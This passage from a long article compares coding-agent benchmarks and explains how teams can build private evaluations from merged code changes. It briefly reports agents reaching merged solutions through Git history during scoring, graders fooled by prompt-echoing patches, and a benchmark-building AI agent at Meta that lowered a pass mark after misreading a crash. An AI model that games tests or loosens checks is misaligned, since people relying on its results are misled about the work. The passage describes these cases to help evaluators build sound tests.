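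Models also differ in how much they gain from higher effort settings. In June, criticalinsights read scores off the published curves for FrontierCode's hardest tasks in *What FrontierCode actually tells*. Fable 5 rose from about 11.5% at low effort to about 31% at maximum, while GPT-5.5 stayed at 5% to 6% throughout, so Fable 5's lead grew from around 6 points to around 25. Claude Opus 4.8 did slightly worse at maximum than one level below it.

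Effort settings change the order of the models in Cursor's current table for CursorBench 4.1, as well as the gaps between their scores. The table covers 12 models in 53 combinations of model and effort setting. Ranking the models at "low" instead of at their best settings reverses the order of 15 of the 66 pairs. Gemini 4 Hydrogen drops from third place, with 61.4% at its best setting, to eleventh, with 23.9% at low.

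The same effort label means different amounts of work for different models, so setting every model to the same level would not make the comparison fair. At "high", GPT-5.6 Sol uses about 16,000 tokens per task and Gemini 4 Argon about 135,000. Cost is a better common scale. Epoch AI keeps every CursorBench setting as a separate entry because each one trades score against cost and speed.

### Ranking agents at equal cost

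The table below gives each of six models' highest CursorBench 4.1 score at any price, at settings that cost an average of $5 or less per task, and at settings that cost an average of $1.50 or less.

| Model | Any price | Up to $5 | Up to $1.50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Neon | 65.4% ($10.67) | 57.7% ($3.07) | 45.5% ($1.26) |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 61.4% ($8.09) | 57.3% ($4.57) | 46.4% ($1.28) |
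| Claude Fable 5.2 | 61.3% ($48.11) | 53.4% ($4.26) | None |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 58.1% ($11.88) | 54.5% ($3.87) | 42.7% ($1.43) |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 54.4% ($8.63) | 49.9% ($3.13) | 43.8% ($1.41) |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 48.4% ($1.14) | 48.4% ($1.14) | 48.4% ($1.14) |

With no price limit, Haiku comes last. With a limit of $1.50, it comes first, and the three cheaper Claude models are in the reverse of their order in the first column. Fable 5.2 beats Opus 5.5 when there is no limit but falls behind it at $5. The leaderboard gives neither margins of error nor the number of tasks, so it isn't clear how many of these reversals would appear again if the test were repeated. The most convincing is Haiku's 5.7-point lead over Opus 5.5 at the lowest limit.

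Models that cost the same to run can take different amounts of time. To reach 48.4%, Haiku takes 166 steps and about 345,000 tokens per task, whereas Opus 5.5 at low effort takes 32 steps and under 20,000 tokens. A developer who waits for each result might still prefer Opus.

A spending limit is a crude way to choose, because it takes no account of what a failure costs. Suppose an agent costs c dollars per task and succeeds with probability p, and each failure costs the team L dollars in engineers' time. The expected cost of a task is then

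c + (1 − p)L

Neon at medium effort costs $1.93 more per task than Haiku at maximum effort and scores 9.3 points higher on CursorBench. If we treat the score as the probability of success, Neon is cheaper overall when a failure costs more than about $21 ($1.93 / 0.093). Repeating this calculation for all 53 entries shows that Haiku, at one setting or another, has the lowest total cost when a failure costs less than $21. Above that, Neon is cheapest, first at medium effort, then at high effort once a failure costs about $58, and at its highest setting only when a failure costs more than about $243. An engineer can easily spend $58 worth of time on a bad patch, so the agent with the lowest price per task will often not have the lowest total cost.

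Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 are never the cheapest choice on these figures. Opus 5.5 does better in Cognition's FrontierCode 2.0 results, which place it at the expensive end of the Pareto frontier, the set of models that no other model beats on score at the same or lower cost. GPT-6 Luna, Haiku and Sol make up the cheap end, and GPT-6.1 Sol does particularly well for its price. On CursorBench, Opus 5.5 is on the frontier only at its medium setting. At $6.54 per task, for example, Opus scores 56.7% and Neon 63.7%. Part of the difference between the two benchmarks may be that Cognition's October table has no score for Neon.

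Rankings by cost can also change when the models stay the same. Cursor has recalculated its costs several times after providers changed their prices, most recently for Sonnet 5.5. In November, Artificial Analysis began using live measurements of how often each model can reuse stored input, which is much cheaper than processing new input. Both leaderboards calculate costs from the price per token, but many developers pay a fixed subscription. These developers are limited by how much work the subscription allows, so the order at equal cost could be different for them.

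## What private code and developers' behaviour show

Even after correction for its scoring rule, harness and prices, a public ranking may not hold on code that no outsider has seen. A few companies have tested agents on such code, and others have recorded what happens to agents' work. Their results mostly support the broad public order, but few of the companies have enough data to show whether close rivals are ranked correctly.

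### Databricks' own merged changes

*Benchmarking Coding Agents on Databricks' Multi-Million Line Codebase* (Gaba, Mathur and colleagues, July 2026) describes a private benchmark that Databricks built to choose coding tools for its engineers. The company's code spans more than ten languages, and its engineers merge thousands of changes a day. The team picked recent, human-written changes that had good tests and touched only a few modules. These changes came from across the company's work, including Scala services and the web front end.

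For each change, the team rewrote the description as a prompt that gave the goal and any constraints but not the solution. They hid the tests from the agent until it said it had finished, then ran every test that depended on the files in the original change. Team members checked each task by hand and rewrote some of the tests, including one that required an exact string. They did not use a language model to judge correctness because, in their experience, this rewards "sounding right over being right".

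The first results were misleading. A few scores looked too good, and the logs showed that agents could still reach the merged solution through the Git history. The team then disconnected each working copy from the repository during the run.

As in other suites built from merged changes, the filters leave out part of the real workload. Here they also exclude changes written entirely by an agent, which may be a large part of the work at a company adopting AI quickly.

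Gaba and colleagues put little weight on gaps of a couple of points and sorted the models and harnesses into three tiers. The top models could solve all kinds of tasks but were expensive. Models in the lower tiers were still very effective on common tasks, often at a much lower price. According to Databricks' logs, about a quarter of the work that engineers gave to agents was simple and about 60% was moderately complex, yet the default models had always been the most expensive. The company decided to send more work to models in the class of Claude Haiku and GPT-5.4 mini.

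The tiers roughly match public leaderboards, with one large exception. GLM 5.2, an open model, was statistically tied with Claude Opus 4.8 and cost $1.28 per task against $1.94. On Terminal-Bench 3.0, where both models ran in Claude Code, Opus 4.8 scored 21.1% and GLM 5.2 scored 5.1%, a gap of about four standard errors by Wang's rule. Cursor reported in July that Opus also led on CursorBench 3.2, by 62.3% to 55.0% at maximum effort.

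Easier tasks could explain much of the difference. Suppose 85% of a team's tasks are routine and two agents each solve 95% of those. If one agent solves 40% of the remaining hard tasks and the other solves 15%, their overall scores are 87% and 83%. A benchmark of ordinary size can't reliably detect that four-point gap, even though the agents differ by 25 points on hard tasks. Gaba and colleagues report that GLM 5.2 could handle even their most difficult tasks, which counts against this explanation. But they are adding harder tasks, so the most difficult ones in this version may not have been very hard.

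If most of a team's work is routine, the tie is the more useful result, because the team would pay a third less for nearly the same output. A team that wants an agent for its hardest problems should give more weight to the Terminal-Bench gap.

Databricks also ran the same models at the same reasoning effort in both Pi, a simple harness, and either Claude Code or Codex. Quality stayed the same, but the cost per task differed more than twofold in some cases, mainly because Pi sent the model about a third as much context on each turn. By contrast, the Center for AI Safety had found score differences of 4 to 15 points between two harnesses on SWE-bench Pro. The harness may affect scores less when the model can solve most of the tasks.

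The article gives neither the number of tasks nor any margins of error, so readers can't tell how close two models had to be to count as tied. Databricks also has a commercial interest in the result, because it serves GLM and has a gateway that can route requests between models, so it benefits if companies decide they need several. I find the tiers and the costs believable, but I wouldn't rely on the order within a tier.

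### Claude Sonnet 5 against Opus 4.8

Databricks' results for one pair of models seem to contradict a well-known public benchmark. Opus 4.8 completed 87% of Databricks' tasks and Sonnet 5 completed 81%. But in June, Cognition announced in *Claude Sonnet 5 is now available in Devin* (2026) that Sonnet 5 outperformed Opus 4.8 on FrontierCode Extended, the full set of 150 tasks. In a post on X, Cognition gave Sonnet 5's score as 53.8% and its pass rate as 57.6%. Lu and colleagues had reported 51.8% for Opus 4.8 three weeks earlier.

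| Suite | Opus 4.8 | Sonnet 5 | Opus 4.8's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Databricks | 87% | 81% | 6 points |
| FrontierCode Extended | 51.8% | 53.8% | −2 points |
| Terminal-Bench 3.0 | 21.1% | 14.6% | 6.5 points |
| CursorBench 3.2, maximum effort | 62.3% | 61.5% | 0.8 points |

The reversal is small enough to be noise. For 150 tasks with one run each, Wang's rule puts the standard error of the difference between two models at about 4.1 points. Cognition's five runs could reduce that to 1.8 points at best. Sonnet 5's two-point lead is therefore between 0.5 and 1.1 standard errors, and Opus 4.8 could easily be the better model on tasks of this kind.

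The six-point gap between Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8 at Databricks is larger but also uncertain. With one run per task, the benchmark would need about 150 tasks for a gap of that size at these scores to be twice its standard error. With fewer tasks, Sonnet 5 would be statistically tied with Opus 4.8, as GLM 5.2 was.

CursorBench 3.2 gives some further support to Opus 4.8, which led at all five effort levels. Its lead was about a point at the top three levels, 3.7 points at medium and 5.4 at low. The five results are not independent, because every level uses the same tasks. But Opus 4.8 is ahead on three of the four suites, and the one exception is very weak evidence of a real reversal.

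A real reversal is possible, because Databricks grades only with tests, while FrontierCode also checks scope and style. Sonnet 5 might write tidier patches but solve fewer tasks. The public figures don't establish this, and neither do later versions of FrontierCode. Cognition warned in June that coming adjustments could slightly change the relative rankings, and its October comparison of versions 1.1 and 2.0 includes neither model.

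Results from the two private suites are more consistent on cost. At Databricks, Sonnet 5 cost $2.09 per task and Opus 4.8 cost $1.94, even though Opus's price per token was about 1.7 times as high, because Sonnet worked longer, read more and used 1.9 times as many tokens. On CursorBench in July, Sonnet 5 also cost more than Opus 4.8 at maximum effort ($6.45 against $5.77) and slightly more at high effort. Sonnet 5 was cheaper at low effort, but Opus 4.8 at low effort cost less than Sonnet 5 at medium effort and scored slightly higher. A team that chose Sonnet 5 for its token price would probably have saved little or nothing unless it also accepted lower scores.

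### CursorBench and experiments on users

Cursor's evaluation engineer, Nate Schmidt, told Anthropic that the company built CursorBench because public scores no longer matched developers' reactions to new models. In a March 2026 post, "How we compare model quality in Cursor", the company says that combining online and offline evaluation keeps its view of models in line with what developers do. The offline part is CursorBench, and the online part compares models or settings on live users.

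According to *When You Measure a Model's Coding Ability, What Are You Actually Measuring?* (2026), the benchmark's tasks begin with Cursor Blame, a tool that traces committed code back to the request that led to it. The requests come from Cursor's own engineers in the course of their work, so each task has a real prompt and a solution that was committed. Some prompts are both brief and wrong. In one task, the user blames the wrong module, and the agent has to notice the mistake.

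This method probably misses some of the hardest requests, because a developer who gives up after an agent fails leaves no committed code to trace. The tasks also depend heavily on Cursor's own code base, and Grok 4.5 had an advantage on the suite because an earlier snapshot of that code was accidentally included in its training data.

TestingCatalog's *Cursor debuts CursorBench-3 to evaluate coding agents* reports that Cursor uses the suite to assess code quality, efficiency and behaviour as well as correctness. The public leaderboard score covers only correctness, so a model can rank highly with code that a reviewer would send back.

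When Cursor published the first CursorBench results, besthub.dev's *Cursor’s Own Large‑Model Benchmark Shakes Up SWE‑bench Rankings* emphasised how much lower some models scored than on SWE-bench. Composer 1.5, one of Cursor's own models, scored 74.8% on SWE-bench and 44.2% on CursorBench. The article concludes that a high SWE-bench score doesn't necessarily mean strong performance on real work. That is fair as a conclusion about score levels, but a large drop doesn't by itself change the models' ranking.

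At high effort, GPT-5.4 scored about 63% on CursorBench and Claude Opus 4.6 scored about 58%. GPT-5.4 also leads in the makers' own SWE-bench Pro figures, but Opus 4.6 came out ahead in the Center for AI Safety's comparison, which used the same harness for both models.

Newer results give a better idea of how stable CursorBench's ranking is. Six models appear both on version 3.2 and in the October table for version 4.0, where Cursor introduced longer tasks. Each model is shown at its best effort setting.

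| Model | CursorBench 3.2 | CursorBench 4.0 | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 70.0% (1) | 46.6% (1) | −23.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 67.2% (2) | 41.7% (2) | −25.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 64.9% (3) | 41.3% (3) | −23.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 61.5% (4) | 34.1% (5) | −27.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 61.1% (5) | 35.9% (4) | −25.2 |
| Composer 2.5 | 56.1% (6) | 27.7% (6) | −28.4 |

Every score fell by more than 23 points, but only one of the 15 pairs of models changed order, and those two had been 0.4 points apart. Composer 2.5, which led on CursorBench at default settings when it came out, is last on both versions.

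The next revision, version 4.1, was smaller but reversed more pairs. Cursor changed the instruction-following tasks and gave agents more time. Eight models have scores on both 4.0 and 4.1, and five of their 28 pairs changed order. The models in each of those pairs had been within three points of each other. Gemini 4 Argon gained 3.6 points and overtook Claude Sonnet 5.5, while GPT-5.6 Sol lost 0.8. Given these changes, a buyer can, as a rough guide, ignore gaps of three or four points.

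Public suites only partly agree with CursorBench. Of the five models scored on both CursorBench 4.0 and FrontierCode 2.0, Claude Opus 5.5 ranks first on each, but the two benchmarks order three of the ten pairs of models differently. CursorBench ranks Gemini 4 Argon above Fable 5.1 and Grok 4.7, and Muse Wonder above Grok 4.7, while FrontierCode reverses all three. Neither version of CursorBench lists a GPT-6 model, so buyers can't use it to choose between Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, the top two models in Cognition's October comparison.

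Live experiments are stronger evidence than any of these tables. A company puts two variants of its agent into production, gives each to a random group of users and compares what the groups do, for example whether they keep the code, undo it or switch to another model. Because users are assigned at random, the mix of easy and hard requests differs between the variants only by chance. These experiments can reveal problems that a correctness score misses, such as an agent that reaches the right answer so slowly that people stop waiting.

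Such experiments need many users. Suppose developers keep 70% of an agent's edits and the company wants to detect a difference of one percentage point. If the edits are independent, the company needs about 17,000 edits with each variant before that difference is twice its standard error. Cursor can easily collect that many. Amplifying, which tracks AI-written code on GitHub, estimates that Cursor's agent signed 376,000 public commits in the last full week of October. A team of thirty developers would wait much longer, and might want to test newer models by the time it had an answer.

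Commentators have read the March post very differently. *When You Measure a Model's Coding Ability, What Are You Actually Measuring?* describes CursorBench as an internal quality-control tool that now also serves as marketing. Heloir Yan (2026), in *Five Charts Cursor Didn't Explain*, thinks the post's charts expose unquestioned assumptions shared by public coding benchmarks. Outsiders can't rerun either the benchmark or the live experiments, so they have to rely on Cursor's claim that the two agree.

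### Start-up code in SWE-bench Pro

SWE-bench Pro allows a more direct comparison, because Scale AI built the benchmark's public and commercial sets in much the same way. The commercial set has 276 tasks from the private code of 18 start-ups. Deng and Da reported these results in September 2025 for the two leading models.

| Model | Public set, 731 tasks | Commercial set, 276 tasks | Change in points |
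|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 23.1% | 14.9% | −8.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 22.7% | 17.8% | −4.9 |

GPT-5 leads Opus 4.1 by 0.4 points on the public set and trails it by 2.9 on the commercial set. The commercial gap is eight tasks, with a standard error of about 2.2 points by Wang's rule, so it could easily be chance. The public lead is even smaller. These results give no reason to think that private code favours Opus 4.1 or that the public ranking was right.

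The fall in scores is better established. GPT-5's drop is about three standard errors and Opus 4.1's a little under two. Deng and Da take the drop as evidence that private code gives a more realistic measure of how well models generalise. Models may have benefited from seeing the public projects in training, but the start-ups' tasks may also be harder. On the public set, no model solved more than 10% of the tasks from some repositories, while some models solved more than half of those from others. With differences this large, choosing a different 18 companies could have moved the commercial scores by several points.

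The standard errors here are probably too small because they were calculated as if the 276 tasks were independent. Tasks from one company share a language, a design and often the same difficulties, so a model that is good with one start-up's framework scores higher on all of that start-up's tasks.

### Ten tasks from licensed company code

Real-SWE, from September 2026, comes closest to testing complete coding tools on entire jobs. Specific Labs licensed production code from companies for the benchmark, including the code for an events app with more than 200,000 users and a service that processes bank statements. Each model ran in a harness meant for developers, such as Claude Code for Fable 5.1 and Codex for GPT-6 Astra.

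One task is to repair a billing service that has stopped adding tax to invoices. Some businesses on the platform set their own tax rate, some need a rate from an outside tax provider, and some collect no tax. Certain customers are exempt regardless of the business. The agent must also report addresses that the provider rejects but still let the invoice go through, and file each settled sale with the provider. It gets working copies of the outside services to test against. According to Specific Labs, the prompts are about as detailed as those in DeepSWE, and agents can find any requirement that isn't in the prompt by looking around.

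Eight agents tried each of the ten tasks eight times.

| Agent's model | Successful runs out of 80 | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 31 | 38.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 27 | 33.8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 25 | 31.2% |
| GLM 5.3 | 23 | 28.8% |
| Grok 4.6 | 19 | 23.8% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 19 | 23.8% |
| Kimi K3 | 15 | 18.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 13 | 16.2% |

A task that one agent always solves and another never does shifts the difference between their scores by ten points, twice Fable 5.1's lead over Astra. Replacing the billing task with a different one could put Astra first.

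One way to test whether ten tasks can separate two agents is to count how many tasks each one wins by succeeding more often than the other. If the agents were equally good and never tied, one or the other would still win at least eight of the ten about 11% of the time, so an agent would need to win nine before chance became an unlikely explanation. Fable 5.1 succeeded in only four more runs than Astra across the whole suite, so it could have won nine tasks only if most of those wins were by a single run.

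Five of these models also appear in Cognition's SWE-2 announcement. The table below ranks these five on each suite, using Cognition's published scores.

| Model | Real-SWE | FrontierCode 1.1 | DeepSWE 1.1 | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Terminal-Bench 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 1 | 2 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Grok 4.6 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Kimi K3 | 4 | 5 | 3 | 5 | 4 |
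| GPT-5.6 Sol | 5 | 4 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Pairs reversed from Real-SWE | | 2 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 4 of 10 |

The Real-SWE results can't establish whether FrontierCode or DeepSWE better predicts performance on private work. A random ordering of the five models would match Real-SWE's ranking at least as well as FrontierCode's does about one time in nine, and at least as badly as DeepSWE's does about one time in four. Real-SWE's own ranking is also uncertain.

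It is more useful for pairs with a large gap, such as Fable 5.1 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which FrontierCode and DeepSWE rank in opposite orders. Fable leads by 22.6 points on Real-SWE and by 10.1 points on CursorBench 4.0, where even its lowest effort setting scores higher than Sol's highest and costs less per task. Neither result is conclusive alone, but the two suites use different private code, and Fable is also far ahead on Terminal-Bench 4. A buyer who had rejected Fable 5.1 because of its DeepSWE ranking would probably have made a mistake.

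The private suites disagree even with each other about models that are closer together. The six models on both Real-SWE and CursorBench 4.0 are Fable, Sol, GLM 5.3, Muse Spark 1.3, Grok 4.6 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. Gemini 3.8 Flash is second of the six on Real-SWE and last on CursorBench. Among the five models other than Fable, six of the ten pairs are ranked in opposite order by the two suites, three are ranked in the same order, and one is tied on Real-SWE. Those five models are within three points of one another on CursorBench, so their order there means little.

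Public rankings also disagree on the order of the top two models. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that Epoch AI's index of software-engineering benchmarks scores Fable 5.1 at 167 and Astra at 164, the same order as Real-SWE. Astra leads on the general index, by 166 to 164, and has large leads over Fable 5.1 on DeepSWE, FrontierCode 2.0 and FrontierSWE v2. Whether Real-SWE matches the public order therefore depends on which public ranking a buyer was using.

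### Merged code and working standards

All the private suites grade patches that agents wrote for a test. Records of ordinary work show how agents' code fares outside tests, and they cover far more code. Amplifying found that Cursor's agent opened 858,450 public pull requests over eight weeks from late August, and that 72.7% of them were merged.

This figure offers some evidence of how people use Cursor, but it can't be used to rank Cursor's models because it doesn't separate them. It covers only the background agent, because edits that developers make through the editor appear under their own names. In a recent sample, 4,194 people had opened 12,600 pull requests, but Amplifying doesn't say how many of those people were merging changes into their own projects, where nobody else needs to approve them.

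Separate merge rates for each model could still mislead, because developers choose which model to use for each job. Schmidt's team at Cursor, for example, uses Claude Fable 5 on its hardest problems and lighter models for routine work. An example with two invented agents shows how this can distort a comparison.

| Agent | Easy changes merged | Hard changes merged | Share of its work that is hard | Overall merge rate |
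|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avocet | 90% | 60% | 80% | 66% |
| Merlin | 85% | 50% | 20% | 78% |

Avocet is better at both kinds of change, but its merge rate is 12 points lower because developers trust it with harder work. To correct for this, researchers would have to compare similar tasks or, better, assign tasks to agents at random. Collecting more pull requests would not remove the bias.

The same problem affects surveys of developers' preferred models, and those preferences also depend on price, speed and habit. None of the studies here measures how much more time developers save with one agent than with another. METR's maintainer study comes closer to measuring this than any suite that uses only tests.

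In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models tasks that Epoch AI's staff do regularly. Most were not programming tasks, and they included graphic design and planning research projects. The models had to gather context and use tools, and the researchers graded the results as they would an employee's work. Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied for first with an average of 65%. The two models also have similar scores on Epoch's general index, so for this pair the public scores were a good guide to rank.

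Public rankings were a poorer guide to whether the models could do the job. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported on six models, including the two that now top the index. None met the standard that Epoch sets for employees. A company could therefore choose the best available model from a public ranking and still have to check or redo much of its work. How far this applies to coding is unclear, because tests can catch many programming errors automatically and nothing similar exists for a research plan.

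### How the studies compare

| Source | Real-work measure | Agreement with public order | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaba and colleagues | Hidden tests on Databricks' merged changes | Similar tiers, except that GLM 5.2 ties with Opus 4.8 | Moderate for tiers and cost, weak within a tier |
| Cursor, CursorBench 4.0 | Correctness on requests from real sessions | Same leader as FrontierCode 2.0, with three of ten pairs reversed | Moderate for large gaps, weak below about four points |
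| Cursor, live experiments | Users' behaviour with different variants | Cursor uses them to keep its evaluations in line with developers' behaviour | Strong design, but outsiders can't check the results |
| Deng and Da | Hidden tests on 18 start-ups' code | Top two swap places by eight tasks | Weak for order, fairly strong for lower scores |
| Specific Labs | Success on ten tasks in licensed company code | Two to seven of ten pairs reversed, depending on the public suite | Very weak for close pairs, some value for large gaps |
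| METR | Maintainers' decisions on patches | Same leader, with three of ten pairs reversed | Strong for lower scores, weak for order |
| Hong and colleagues | Epoch AI's standards for its own staff | Top two tied, and close on the general index | Little bearing on coding |
| Amplifying | Share of public pull requests merged | No comparison between models | None for order |

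## Testing agents on your own tasks

A team with a few months of merged changes can use them to build its own benchmark. For each change, it can restore the code to its earlier state, ask several agents to make the change, and grade the results, as Databricks did on a larger scale. The steps below are in order.

### The decision and the shortlist

The team should first write down the decision it has to make and the smallest difference in results that would change it. The decision should be more specific than which agent is best. For example, the team might plan to move everyone from Claude Opus 5.5 to the cheaper Claude Haiku 5.5 unless Haiku's completion rate on the team's tasks is at least ten percentage points lower. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends fixing this threshold before the first run, because otherwise people tend to decide that whatever difference they find is big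 enough to matter.

Public rankings are good enough for making a shortlist. Microsoft's *What AI benchmarks are not telling you* (2026) advises using public scores to rule out weak models and a team's own tests to choose among the rest. Three or four candidates are usually enough, including the agent the team uses now. Each candidate adds a full set of runs, and six would give 15 pairs to compare, some of which would probably look different by chance. The top few models on a leaderboard are often too close to separate, so it makes sense to pick one or two from each price range.

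### Turning merged changes into tasks

The team sorts its recent changes by kind, such as bug fixes, features and refactoring, and randomly samples tasks from each kind in proportion to how often it occurs. It can add extra hard tasks to distinguish better between strong agents, but then it has to weight the results to match the real workload. Suppose hard changes are 20% of the real workload and half of the suite. An agent that passes 90% of routine tasks and 40% of hard ones scores 65% on the suite, but it would pass 80% of the real workload.

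Some of the sampled changes will have no usable tests or no record of the original request. Shayanfar and colleagues advise listing these as coverage gaps, because silently dropping them can make the test easier than the real work. If there are many, engineers can write grading criteria instead. *When Coding Agents Outpace Review* (2026) uses 750 expert-checked criteria for 43 tasks from established company code, or about 17 per task. Its automated grader reached 95.2% agreement with a consensus of independent experts. The best of 11 configurations fully met the request on only 14% of the tasks.

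Each task then needs a prompt. Databricks rewrote the description of each change to give the goal without the solution. Another option is to reuse the prompt a developer typed, as Meta did for a private suite of 132 tasks described in *REAP* (Jha, Paltenghi and colleagues, 2026). Real prompts keep the vagueness and in-house jargon that agents will meet in practice, but reusing them works only when a single request led to a single change. Jha and colleagues left out every change that came from more than one conversation with an agent, so their suite doesn't cover work that takes some discussion.

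For the duration library, a good prompt would report that "1h 30m" crashes the parser and ask for durations with spaces to work. Adding that the parser never strips spaces would give away most of the fix. A quick check is to show the prompt to an engineer who hasn't seen the change. If they can describe the fix without opening the code, the prompt reveals too much.

The tests that came with each change become the hidden tests, but they often need repair. OpenAI points out that such tests can be too strict, because their authors wrote them to check one specific change. Every hidden test of the new behaviour should fail on the old code and pass with the reference patch. InstaLILY's *Every merged PR is a benchmark*, in which the company tests its own coding agent, adds that the failure on the old code must come from the program's behaviour. If a test fails only because a function doesn't exist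 yet, an agent could pass by creating an empty function with the right name.

Two simple trials find many of the remaining faults. The first is to submit a useless patch, which reveals tests that are too easy to pass. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* tried this with a fake agent that only repeated its instructions. Some graders gave the agent credit, and one gave it full marks because that grader was checking for words that appeared in the prompt. The second trial is to run a real agent on every task and read the patches that fail, which reveals tests that reject good work.

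Tests can also fail for reasons unrelated to the code. Jha and colleagues ran each test three times on the old code and counted only the third result, because early runs often failed while Meta's systems were still setting up the environment.

The agent must not be able to look up the answer. Databricks had to cut its working copies off from the Git history. On a company network, an agent can also find the answer in places such as code-review tools and chat archives. Jha and colleagues couldn't block these without breaking the agent's normal tools, so they removed any prompt that identified the original change by number, which an agent could have used to find the solution.

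### Running and grading

Each agent should run the way the team's developers would run it, with the same harness version, instruction files, reasoning effort and limits on time and spending. Jha and colleagues gave a basic harness instruction files describing Meta's coding conventions and internal tools, and its solve rate rose by 6.4 points, but the same files didn't help a better-equipped harness. If the team has spent months tuning files for its current agent, a new agent needs a comparable set for a fair comparison. Running all the candidates within the same few days also helps, because providers sometimes update their models.

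Three runs per task is a sensible minimum. When InstaLILY ran two agents three times each on 46 tasks, 26% of task verdicts changed between attempts by the same agent. In a five-task comparison described in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, one configuration led another by 0.054 points on a 0-to-1 scale after one run per task. One unusually low score accounted for the whole lead, and after three fresh runs the lead was 0.0035. The team should average each task's runs before comparing agents, rather than count every run as a separate task.

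Testers should count crashes and failed starts separately from tasks the agent attempted and failed. *Benchmark Factory* (Shahidi, Poon and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Meta in which an AI agent builds private benchmarks from merged code changes. In one early suite, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0% because its model name was invalid. The benchmark-building agent mistook this for low ability and lowered the pass mark. Anyone who checked the run logs first would have seen that the model never started.

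Once the tests have narrowed the field to two agents, engineers should review some of the passing patches without knowing who wrote them. As in METR's study of open-source maintainers, the team can mix in human-written patches it has already merged and ask for the main reason for each rejection. In that study, the possible reasons were that the patch didn't do its job, broke other code or was of poor quality. With 20 patches from each agent, an acceptance rate has a standard error of up to 11 percentage points, so the review will detect only a large difference in quality. The reasons for rejection are useful even if it detects none.

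The final comparison covers each agent's pass rate, the share of its passing patches that reviewers accept, its cost per task including failed attempts, and the time it takes. If the agents are too similar in quality to separate, the team can choose based on cost and speed. If one agent is better but more expensive, the team needs to estimate how much of engineers' time a failed task takes.

### Fullscript's benchmark of one service

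Fullscript, a health-technology company, built a benchmark from the code of one service, which turns patients' details and lab results into health interpretations. A plausible but wrong change to the code could make those interpretations less safe or break another program that reads the service's output.

Engineers sorted six months of merged commits by the part of the service they affected, and made 36 tasks in eight families. Twenty-three tasks require writing code. The other 13 require a code review, an answer about the repository or a design plan, because much of developers' work never produces a patch. Most of the code tasks are routine, but some contain a trap, such as a service-wide rule that ordinary unit tests don't check. The mix follows the real workload, except that changes to data formats get extra weight because mistakes there are riskier.

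Every attempt gets two grades. The first is whether the solution is complete, which for code means passing the hidden tests and all other checks. The second estimates, from 0 to 100, how much of the work would already be done if an engineer took over. A patch that breaks a clinical safety rule or an agreed data format gets zero on the second grade, even if it passes its tests.

Fullscript first compared three Claude models in Claude Code, with one run per task. It then added two open models. These couldn't load the company's add-on "skills" (packs of instructions and tools), so Fullscript reran the Claude models without the skills.

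| Model | Solved out of 36, usual set-up | Solved out of 36, without skills |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22 | 24 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 21 | 26 |
| GLM-5 | | 20 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 16 | 14 |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | | 15 |

Sonnet and Opus changed places between the two rounds. Over both rounds, Opus solved 47 of 72 tasks and Sonnet solved 46. Fullscript made Sonnet its default because it cost less than half as much. That choice is reasonable given these results, although Opus could still be several points better. Opus's 12-task lead over Haiku in the second round is much stronger evidence of a real difference. An exact paired test gives a p-value of about 0.05 if the two models' successes overlapped as little as possible, and a smaller one if they overlapped more.

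The second comparison tested two skill packs, separately and together, on the 23 code tasks. Eight of the nine set-ups with skills did at least as well as the same model without them, but the largest gain was two tasks. Each model's three set-ups were compared with the same baseline run, so one unlucky baseline could make all three look helpful. Fullscript recommends one of the packs for safety-rule tasks because Opus solved six with it instead of four, and Sonnet seven instead of five. These gains are weak evidence that the pack works, but a good reason to test it on more tasks of this kind.

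The third comparison kept Sonnet and changed the harness.

| | Claude Code | Pi |
|---|---|---|
| Solved out of 36 | 18 | 22 |
| Cost of all 36 tasks | $35.28 | $22.66 |
| Cost per solved task | $1.96 | $1.03 |
| Average time per task | 4 min 1 s | 6 min 38 s |

The two harnesses had the same result on 30 tasks. Of the other six, Pi must have solved five and Claude Code one, which gives a p-value of 0.22. Sonnet solved 22 and 24 tasks in Claude Code in the earlier rounds, under somewhat different settings, so its 18 here may have been a poor run. The cost difference is more believable, especially since Databricks also found Pi cheaper.

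Fullscript acknowledges several weaknesses. It ran each task only once per set-up, and it says the resulting noise is larger than the gaps between the models. Most of the routine tasks were too easy to separate strong models, so the ranking depends on a handful of hard ones. The company had tuned its set-up for Claude, and an Anthropic model judged the free-text answers. Only the cost ratios within each comparison are safe to use, because Fullscript reports costs inconsistently. It gives $3.91 "per run" for Sonnet in the first comparison and $35.28 for the whole suite in the third. If a run is one task, the cost per task fell by three quarters.

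### How many tasks are needed

Suppose a team runs two agents on 60 tasks. Agent A alone solves eight, agent B alone solves four, and they get the same result on the other 48. A leads by four tasks, or 6.7 percentage points. If the agents were equally good, each of the 12 tasks on which they differ would be like a coin toss, and 12 tosses split at least as unevenly as eight to four about 39% of the time (p = 0.39). The result is therefore weak evidence that A is better. The 12 tasks would have to split at least ten to two, a lead of 13 percentage points, for p to fall below 0.05.

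The team can estimate beforehand how many tasks it needs. If d is the true difference between two agents' pass rates and q is the share of tasks on which their results differ, the number of tasks is about

N = (1.96√q + 0.84√(q − d²))² / d²

The 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% significance threshold, and the 0.84 to 80% power, meaning the test will detect a real difference of size d four times out of five. If the difference is 6 points and the agents disagree on 15% of tasks, N is (0.759 + 0.322)²/0.0036, or about 325.

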